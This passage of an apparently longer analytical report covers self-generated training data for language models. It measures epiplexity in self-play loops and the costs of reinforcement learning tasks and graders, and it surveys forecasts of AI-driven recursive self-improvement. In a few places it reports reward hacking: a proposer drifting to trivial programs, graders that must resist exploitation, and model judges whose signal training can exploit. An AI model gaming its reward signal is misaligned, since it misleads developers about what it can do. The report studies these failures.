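The length of the model measures the learnable information in the data, called epiplexity, and whatever the model leaves unexplained is noise to this learner. A million copies of one sum need only a very short model, which leaves almost nothing unexplained. A million random digits also need only a very short model, but it leaves almost everything unexplained. Neither dataset teaches the learner much, however large it grows. A million varied algebra problems with worked solutions would need a long model, because it has to include the rules that connect them. The split between learnable information and noise also depends on the learner, so advanced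 algebra may look like random digits to a small language model.

Liu and colleagues estimated learnable information by training a model on the data and measuring how much better it predicted the data afterwards than on first reading. They then ran Absolute Zero's training algorithm for nine rounds on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The table covers two of Absolute Zero's three kinds of task: finding an input that gives a known output and writing a program from examples.

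| Round | Find an input: solver's reward | Find an input: learnable information (thousand bits) | Write a program: solver's reward | Write a program: learnable information (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 49 | −0.30 | 76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 49 | −0.27 | 459 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 50 | −0.16 | 77 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 181 | −0.19 | 462 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 49 | −0.15 | 474 |

On the input-finding tasks, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but the ninth round's data contained no more learnable information than the first's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward can rise even when the loop has stalled. Zhao and colleagues had already seen Absolute Zero's proposer drift towards programs that return their input unchanged. A solver can score perfectly on these programs without learning anything.

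The measurements are less convincing than the idea. Over the nine rounds, the program-writing estimates are all either about 76 or between 459 and 474. The method takes its estimate from whichever pass over the data gives the shortest total description, so the jumps may mean only that a different pass was selected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that learnable information isn't always useful for the task.

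In a separate experiment, they gave data from one proposer to solvers of different sizes. Learnable information rose with solver size and then fell, which they attribute to the largest solvers memorising the data. They recommend updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, increasing the model's size or the length of its reasoning over time, and having the proposer look for outside material about the solver's weaknesses. They have not built a system that does all of this. SPICE's modest gain from documents supports the last recommendation, although its documents came from a fixed collection.

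### A pool of checked programs that grows each round

In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Martin Schröder of the company Swedish Embedded repeated the loop with an exact checker and new tasks in every round. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to predict what short Lua programs would print, without writing out any reasoning.

1. The model reads part of the Lua manual and writes programs about it.
2. It predicts the output of each program four times.
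3. An interpreter runs the program and records what it really prints.
4. If at least one of the four predictions was wrong, the program joins a pool.
5. Schröder trains a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, with the interpreter's output as the target. This copy writes the programs for the next round.

The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Unlike STaR, the method also teaches the model answers that it never produced, so it does not depend on the model occasionally getting an answer right. The model generates the questions, but the answers come from outside it, so Zenil's argument does not apply.

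Schröder ran the whole procedure four times and tested every model on 2,340 new programs. As a control, he trained models once on programs that the original model had written and mispredicted, with no intermediate rounds.

| Model | Programs in training | Right on the new exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
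| Control, trained once | 900 | 12.4% |
| Control, trained once | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Three rounds roughly doubled accuracy, but the single-run control produced three quarters of that gain, so most of the improvement seems to come from the amount of checked data. The remaining 2.1 points have a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so the experiment doesn't establish that letting each improved model write the next set of programs helped. The three rounds also used 57 percent more training steps than the control, not counting the compute used to write and predict programs.

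The rate of gain also fell, from about 0.8 points per 100 new programs in the second round to about 0.24 in the third. The model still mispredicted about half of the programs it wrote for the third round, so it was not running out of mistakes.

The results had looked better on an earlier exam, made up of 889 programs that the original model had failed to predict. Scores on that exam rose from 12 right answers to between 92 and 131 after the first round. On the new exam, which Schröder did not select in this way, the first round produced no measurable improvement. He had registered success criteria in advance, and the procedure met them on the old exam but not on the new one.

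On the old exam, the third-round models also got wrong between 14 and 30 percent of the programs that their predecessors had got right, although their training data included all of their predecessors' data and more. Most of these changes are probably noise, because retraining on identical data with a different random seed also changed many answers but left the average the same.

As in Sick and colleagues' experiments, training improved the answers the model gave without reasoning but did not take it beyond what it could already do by reasoning first. The original Qwen3-4B got at least 47.3 percent of the new exam right when it wrote out its reasoning, almost three times the score of the best trained version without reasoning. Schröder found no gain when he applied his wider training system to changes in real software projects or to a model with 27 billion parameters. The work is a preprint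 from one company and covers one model and one kind of task.

### Conditions for collapse, plateau and continued gain

What counts as a round differs between experiments. In STaR and Schröder's method, each round generates a large batch of data and trains on it. Reinforcement learning samples from the updated model at every step, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps were in effect 10,400 short rounds. Allowing for this difference, the results follow a rough pattern.

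| Outcome | Usual conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Unfiltered output replaces earlier data, or the model can influence or exploit its own evaluation signal | OPT-125m on its own text; Command R7B as its own judge; SCOPE without its safeguards |
| Plateau | The signal is exact, but the supply of tasks is small or stays at one level of difficulty | ReST-EM's second round on 2,342 programming problems; Yue and colleagues' run on 2,000 mathematics problems |
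| Continued gain | An outside source settles what is right, and the supply of suitable tasks is large or keeps growing | AlphaGo Zero; DeepSeek-R1-Zero; Schröder's three rounds |

Improvement plateaus once the model solves most of its practice problems, because nearly every attempt then earns the same reward and further training mostly fits the details of those problems. A large collection of problems delays the plateau. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving while training on a fixed set of questions, but the set contained tens of thousands and the model started from a low success rate. New tasks help only if they are not too hard for the solver, which SPICE's reward for the proposer is meant to ensure.

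Evidence for continued gain is much stronger in games than in language. AlphaGo Zero kept improving through millions of games, and every position it reached gave it a new training example with an exact result. In Schröder's experiment, gains lasted for three rounds but shrank relative to the data added. ProRL's long training is the strongest evidence for language models, although its developers also limited drift. None of the language-model results clearly shows that gains compound. Testing for that requires a control like Schröder's, with the same amount of data and no intermediate models.

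Open-ended tasks lack the first condition for continued gain, and developers have to delay collapse by other means. Kuba and colleagues reported that Language Self-Play could continue more or less indefinitely once they added a reward for quality, but their evidence that the answers improved came from a model judge. Without its safeguards, SCOPE did not fail until the third round, so a loop that is about to fail can appear to work for as long as most of these experiments last.

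## What the loop costs

Strozzi's two rounds ran on a single graphics card because the attempts were short programs and the checker used almost no computation. The loop costs far more when attempts are long, most of them fail, and people have to build the tasks. Developers pay for generating and evaluating attempts, including the failures they discard, for the training step, and for human work on tasks and graders. A grader is the set of tests, rubric or judge that scores attempts at a task.

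### Cost per accepted example

When developers fine-tune a model only on the outputs that pass, as in ReST-EM, each one costs

cost per accepted example = (generation cost + evaluation cost per attempt) / acceptance rate

The cost of an accepted example includes the failed attempts, so it equals the cost of one attempt divided by the acceptance rate. If attempts are 10,000 tokens long and 1 percent of them pass, developers must generate a million tokens on average to get one accepted example. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, value computing time at $15 per million generated tokens, the price xAI then charged for its Grok 4 model. At that price, the accepted example costs $15. The training step adds little, since the model trains on only one token for every hundred it generated.

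The cost of evaluation depends on who or what reads the attempts. The table assumes that a model's price for reading text is a fifth of its price for writing it, and that an expert costs $100 an hour and needs an hour per attempt. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study needed slightly longer per comparison.

| Evaluation signal | Evaluation per attempt | Evaluation per accepted example | Total per accepted example |
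|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker matching a number | about $0 | about $0 | $15 |
| Model judge, 500-token verdict | $0.04 | $3.75 | $18.75 |
| Model judge, 10,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.18 | $18 | $33 |
| Human expert | $100 | $10,000 | $10,015 |

A judge that reads every attempt and gives a short verdict raises the total cost by a quarter, while one that works through the problem itself more than doubles it. Repeated checks cost less if the judge stops at the first unfavourable verdict. In the earlier example, a wrong solution had an 80 percent chance of passing each of 15 checks, so it would receive about five verdicts on average.

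A lax evaluation signal makes generating data look more efficient than it is. If a checker also accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, as in the earlier calculation, each accepted example takes about 168,000 tokens instead of a million. But only 17 percent of those examples are right, and each right one still takes a million tokens. Developers who compare signals by tokens per accepted example would therefore choose the worse one.

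The acceptance rate matters more than any other term. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, an accepted example takes 1 million tokens if 1 percent of attempts pass, 100,000 if 10 percent pass, and 20,000 if 50 percent pass. As training raises the rate, accepted examples of the tasks the model practises take fewer tokens. Developers then move on to harder tasks, where few attempts pass and each attempt is often longer.

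### Paying for groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, but it wastes compute when every attempt in a group fails, because the group then gives no training signal. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell them training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2 percent, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 72 percent of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 27 percent of the time. The larger group wastes fewer tasks but uses four times as much compute.

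The training step also takes a larger share of the computation, because the model trains on every attempt. *RL Environments*, an unsigned web overview, repeats an estimate by the company Introl that generating samples takes roughly 80 percent of the computation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which leaves about a fifth for training and scoring. These shares would differ with longer attempts or other graders.

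For reinforcement learning on a task that someone has to build, the formula becomes

cost per task = building cost + runs × attempts per run × (generation + evaluation + training cost per attempt)

The building cost was close to zero for the school mathematics problems that early work used, since the questions and answers already existed.

### What reinforcement learning has cost in computation

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-documented open model, was trained on 5.3 million of its own attempts at problems. If those attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the run generated about 53 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the FineWeb pretraining dataset. The average is a guess, because the length of attempts changed during training.

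*RL Environments* also quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the first phase of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, or roughly $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. If that phase corresponds to the R1-Zero run, each attempt cost about 19 cents and a group of 16 cost about $3. Less efficient chip use would raise these costs.

Tasks in which a model works as a software agent are much more expensive, because the attempts are much longer. Erdil and colleagues put the average attempt on SWE-bench Verified at about 20,000 tokens and on the leading training tasks of August 2025 at about 100,000. Epoch AI had found such lengths growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts per task, the calculation is

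500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

Developers use a task in several research and production runs. With five runs, the total comes to $2,400.

Several of these inputs are assumptions. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1's training, but Guo and colleagues report 16 per question, which would cut the total to $600. The $15 price is what xAI charged customers, so it measures what the company could have earned by selling the computing time. Running the chips may cost less. Erdil and colleagues also founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks and benefits if laboratories conclude that they should pay more for them. Even so, attempt length alone explains most of the gap between 19 cents for an R1-Zero attempt and $7.50 for an agent's.

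Spending on all training after pretraining has risen too. *RL Environments* cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimates for Meta's Llama models: under $1 million for the first Llama in 2023, $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2, and over $50 million for Llama 3.1, which had a post-training team of about 200 people. These totals include human feedback and salaries as well as computation.

### The price of tasks and graders

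Once developers run out of problems with known answers, they need environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act. An environment might be a software project with its tests, or a copy of a shopping website with realistic listings. Each task in it needs an instruction and a grader. The table gives the prices that buyers and sellers have reported.

| Item | Reported price | Source of the figure |
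|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two company founders, independently |

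These figures come from interviews and trade reporting, not published accounts, and interviewees who sell tasks have some reason to quote high prices. A copy of a website can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task may be modest, while a coding environment more often contains a single task.

Mechanize explains on a page for job applicants how it creates a software engineering task. One engineer has the idea, builds the grader and checks the result, and a typical task takes about a week. The engineer writes little code, because the company considers people too slow at it, and instead directs coding agents that write the tests and analyse other agents' attempts. Quality assurance takes most of the time because the first grader is usually unfair, incomplete, inconsistent between runs or wrong. The engineer has to run long attempts by a leading model, review them, repair the grader and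 try again.

Some of these faults make a capable model fail. In one of the company's examples, the grader looked for a parameter name that the model could not have known. In another, the model followed instructions to push its work to the main branch, but did so on its own copy of the project. The grader checked the original and gave it zero. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about reward hacking, and one founder said it takes many iterations to check that a grader resists it.

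Mechanize advertises software engineer salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, so a week of an engineer's time costs about $5,800 to $7,700 before equity, bonuses and overheads. That is well above the usual price range for a task. A seller could still recover the cost by selling the same task to several laboratories, or by charging close to $20,000, which is rare. The comparison also suggests that engineers spend much less than a week on many cheaper tasks.

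Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, so that the hardest become learnable as training proceeds, and dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. The better the training works, the sooner developers need harder replacements. Mechanize advises new engineers to take their first idea and make it ten times harder. It expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams to build them, though it also expects AI to do more of the building.

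Erdil and colleagues argue that buying cheap tasks wastes money, because a bad task costing $100 wastes the $2,400 of computation that developers spend on it. They predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices Barber and Denain report reach only the low end of that prediction, but their interviewees support the argument about waste. One laboratory researcher complained of many useless environments built from hastily generated, faulty copies of websites.

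Computation remains the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The two companies differ in size, and both numbers are plans or projections. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought people who could manage task builders and check their work were scarcer than money. One founder said his company could earn more only if it found a way to make more tasks of the required quality.

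### Ord's comparison of training and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compares the improvement from spending more on reinforcement learning with the improvement from spending more on inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy on AIME problems as reinforcement learning compute increases, and the other as inference compute increases. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold range.

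- A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
- A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase.

Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain. Multiplying its compute by m gives about the same gain as multiplying inference tokens by √m. A tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to using about 3 times as many inference tokens, and a 10,000-fold increase is equivalent to using about 100 times as many.

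The accuracies in the charts are OpenAI's measurements, but the slopes are Ord's readings of them, and OpenAI gave no absolute amounts of compute. A later OpenAI chart supports the first reading. Across o1 and its successor o3, reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold and accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent, again about 16 points per tenfold increase. Ord also found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because Ord infers GPT-5's tenfold increase in training from the pattern he is testing. OpenAI has published training curves only for AIME, so the rule might not hold for other kinds of task.

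Ord explains that reinforcement learning seemed to need little compute because it started from almost none, so large increases barely changed the total used for training. The table uses his rule, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row | Inference increase of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
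| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | about 3 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | about 3 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | about 3 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | about 3 times |

Each row gives the same improvement, but the total compute needed for the next one rises steeply once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it, and that only one or two jumps remained after GPT-5 before the steep rise. After o3 appeared, SemiAnalysis had still called laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning "generally small".

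He extends the argument to the jumps between GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies estimate that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference. Under the square-root rule, that corresponds to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, this increase would take five new data centres for each existing chip and five years of the world's electricity. This figure is the product of three rough estimates, so it is much less certain than the slopes.

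### How little each attempt tells the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, offers a reason for the poor returns. Ord estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the process. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is, and it receives that much only when it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the information is

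−p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

For p = 1 percent this is 0.08 bits. The million tokens needed for one accepted example in the earlier calculation therefore supply about 8 bits, while a million pretraining tokens supply roughly 3 million. The gap is wider for longer tasks. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half uses a million generated tokens.

Another possible reason is that attempts get longer as training proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. This alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart if gains depended on the number of steps.

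Ord is cautious about the information argument because it gives only an upper limit on how much a model learns. One bit about success on a valuable task may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of a careless internet comment. Partial credit and on-policy self-distillation can each supply more than one bit per attempt.

### Turning inference into training data

Some of the inference that Ord counts as a running cost can become an investment in the next model. Willison (2025) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer after many wrong turns, developers can cut the wrong turns and train the next model on the clean solution, so that it starts from what o1 had to search for.

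The cost formula shows when this saves money. Suppose developers spend $150,000 on 10,000 accepted examples, at $15 each, and training on them raises the success rate on similar tasks from 1 to 10 percent. A user who can check answers then needs 100,000 tokens per success instead of a million, which saves $13.50 each time. The savings cover the cost of the examples after about 11,000 successes.

Ord considered this possibility in an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he wrote that using more inference during training could have effects ranging from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the benefit of long reasoning can be trained into shorter answers. In small experiments, Sick and colleagues closed about a third of the gap between answers with and without written reasoning,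 and Schröder closed about a fifth.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference is often a better buy than extra reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already solve, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Distillation, better chips and more concise reasoning all contribute to such declines, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training on a model's own output. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which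 tend to be more brittle in other uses.

Epoch AI also doubts the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, an improved training method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO. If the same improvement held for OpenAI's models, reinforcement learning would give about the same return as inference, and Ord's square root would no longer apply. Outsiders cannot check this because the laboratories keep recent training curves confidential. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as a description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025.

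### The 2023 worry about compute

Patel's sceptic expected searching "the space of all possible human thought" to be prohibitively expensive. In mathematics and programming, generating attempts proved affordable, largely because developers did not search that space. A pretrained model is already likely enough to produce correct solutions that DeepSeek could sample complete solutions without a search tree. Epoch AI estimates that the computation cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a year.

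The sceptic was closer to the truth about what happens as tasks get harder. Attempts grew from about 12,000 tokens for an AIME problem to hundreds of thousands for software agents. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining in the first reasoning models. In Grok 4 it used roughly as much as pretraining. The sceptic did not foresee the growth in human work on tasks and graders, which now takes an engineer a week where a recorded answer used to be enough. For open-ended tasks such as business advice, evaluation is still the largest cost, at about $10,000 of expert time per accepted example in the calculation above. Model judges reduce that to a few dollars, but they replace the expert's verdict with a signal that training can exploit.

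## What self-generated data implies for forecasts of AI capability

Some forecasters expect self-generated data to replace human text once companies have used up what exists. Others expect it to speed up progress in fields with exact checkers, mainly mathematics and programming. In the most ambitious forecasts, AI systems will improve their successors by writing training tasks and grading attempts as well as writing code. Anyone who extends these forecasts to all kinds of work must also assume either that developers will find good evaluation signals for open-ended tasks or that skills learned in checkable fields will carry over to those tasks.

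### Patel's forecast of 2023

The sceptic in the Dwarkesh Podcast's debate estimated that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations), a billion times more than the largest models of 2023. Training compute is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the rule he used, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases both by about the same factor. Under this rule, a billionfold increase in compute, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), requires about 4.5 orders of magnitude more text, close to the shortfall of five that he claimed. He expected high-quality text to run out in 2024.

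Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that he did not expect data to block progress because there were many sources of it and many ways to generate more, but he gave no details. Patel himself estimated a 70 percent chance that more compute, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can automate most cognitive work, by 2040. He gave the sceptic a 30 percent chance of being right. He thought language models would fall far short of AGI if self-generated data failed, so his 70 percent estimate depended largely on self-generated data working.

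Models kept improving after 2024. The sceptic had argued that models could not handle long tasks, citing SWE-bench, where GPT-4 then scored 1.7 percent and Claude 2 scored 4.8 percent. By 2026, models were saturating software engineering benchmarks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), although the audits of SWE-bench Verified showed that such scores overstate what the models can do.

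The sceptic's compute estimate also looks too high. In 2025, the automated system AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a billionfold increase takes 13 to 15 years, so the increase had barely begun by 2025. But one workshop paper is a low standard, and agents did much worse when Kirgis and colleagues gave them harder research questions.

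### Why the loop's share of progress is unknown

Progress without 100,000 times more text does not show that self-generated data made up for the missing text. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that added training compute does not explain. Suppose a new model used four times as much compute as last year's model, but last year's methods would have needed 12 times as much to match it. The remaining factor of three counts as algorithmic progress. It includes the effects of better model designs, cleaner web text, expert-written examples, distillation and self-generated data, and the calculation does not separate them.

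The total is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold progress a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole training process. Estimates of training compute have been unreliable since 2024, and laboratories have published little about how results improve with more reinforcement learning and almost nothing about how much they spend on data.

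Researchers also disagree about how much progress comes from data. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. He points to the billions of dollars that companies pay doctors, academics and other experts to write questions and worked answers. If he is right, some of what looks like self-improvement comes from human work. Others argue that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of text would matter less.

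Isolating the loop's effect would take two models that differ only in whether they were trained with self-generated data. Schröder ran a narrower control on a 4-billion-parameter model, but the published data that Cunningham and colleagues collected include no such comparison for a leading model. Company announcements do not provide one either. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, does not mention this.

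### The case for rapid progress

In its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects full automation of coding to lead within a year to systems better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The group's forecasts draw on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In an April 2026 update, the group estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At a doubling time of four months, a 12-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or about a working year, in two and a half years.

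Cunningham and colleagues collect several statements from 2026 in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe AI research as already speeding up. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic said that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. It also said that its models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

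The strongest outside evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after more than two months of access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but was not confident in this.

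In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi says that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027* and that a naive extrapolation suggests full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. By RSI he means AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next.

The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much models improved more broadly. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The study measures how fast models improve but does not show how much of the improvement came from training on their own output.

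The loop matters to the fast view because models could take over the work that now makes it expensive. In Patel's debate, the believer imagined millions of copies of a future model writing more efficient code and giving themselves feedback for fine-tuning. Cunningham and colleagues think developers could automate some of the work of building training environments. An engineer now needs about a week to build and check one hard task, so automating this would remove a large constraint if the models' graders were accurate.

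### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Faster research does not necessarily keep getting faster, because improvements also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The third term is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

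The condition then requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. If the effect is larger, progress speeds up by itself, and if it is smaller, progress slows down unless companies add people or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. This is below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

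The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The same 9 percent gain per point would then exceed the threshold. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4 percent per point. Research effort has probably also grown faster since companies began using coding agents heavily, which would raise the threshold.

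Even a self-sustaining acceleration could remain narrow, because the feedback requires only the capabilities that help find better algorithms. Many of these, such as making a program run faster, are easy to check. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics while other kinds of work improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of a process until the parts it cannot improve determine the total cost.

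In the earlier cost estimates, an accepted example cost $15 to generate and $10,000 for experts to evaluate, so making generation free would save only 0.15 percent. With an exact checker, it would save almost the whole cost. This is why the loop could become much cheaper for code but hardly any cheaper for business advice.

### Reed's argument that signal is the limit

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. He argues that models become good at what they practise, and programmers, unlike people in most jobs, have left an enormous record of their work online. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have needed tens of billions of hours to write equivalent examples for models to learn from. He thinks most other kinds of work lack such examples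 now.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency cannot help when there are no relevant examples at all, in reply to the usual answer that future models will need fewer examples. He also distinguishes writing about a task from doing it. For example, Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. He compares learning a task from text about it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

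Simulation is the other obvious way to fill the gap, and it would keep the whole loop inside a data centre. Reed gives two reasons why it might fail. First, automated researchers could not tell whether success in a simulated task meant success in the real one, so they would improve benchmark scores without knowing whether anything else had improved. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law.

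Second, he thinks that market preferences cannot be simulated, because some of them do not exist until people act on them. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge scattered among many people. Suppose developers simulate the customers of a second shop to train a model that gives business advice. The simulator can use everything people have written about shopping, but the residents of a particular street will not decide whether to leave their usual shop until they see the new one, its prices and how its competitors respond. A model trained in the simulation would learn which plans work on simulated customers, and those plans might not work on real ones.

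Reed calls this second reason the more speculative one, and its strict form goes too far. Supermarkets predict tomorrow's demand for milk from past sales, and a simulation built on those sales could provide useful practice. The claim is more convincing for new ventures. Neither the judges nor the machine learning models in McKenzie and Sansone's study predicted much about how Nigerian firms would do. Whether a simulation helps the loop depends on whether it predicts real results better than the signals developers already have, and that is likely to differ between markets.

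Reed concludes that companies will have to get the missing data by deploying AI in the economy, which takes time and requires customers willing to share information. Owners of industrial and business data would then have more bargaining power than they realise. He admits that his claim about what data the companies lack is partly a guess.

### Patel's doubts about training skills in advance

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from how laboratories spend money. Companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they will not.

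Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide, as part of her work, whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was easy to train. Patel replies that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. The cost estimates from the previous section support him. Building one task costs up to about $2,000, and training on it can cost $2,400. If a laboratory worker paid $50 an hour spends ten hours a year on the slides, recovering the $4,400 would take almost nine years, even if one training task is enough.

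Supporters of the fast view reply that companies only need to automate AI researchers, who will then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied researchers for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require a model that can make slides for consultants, so the laboratories' spending on such skills suggests that they expect models to keep generalising poorly. But a simpler explanation for the spending is that customers will pay for those skills now. Patel accepts that teaching a model common tools once is more efficient than having it learn them separately for every user.

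He also points out that gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards have no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining, and he cites Ord's pessimistic estimate. He expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He expects AGI within a decade or two, which from 2025 means between 2035 and 2045, so his view has changed little since 2023.

### Agents working on unpublished research questions

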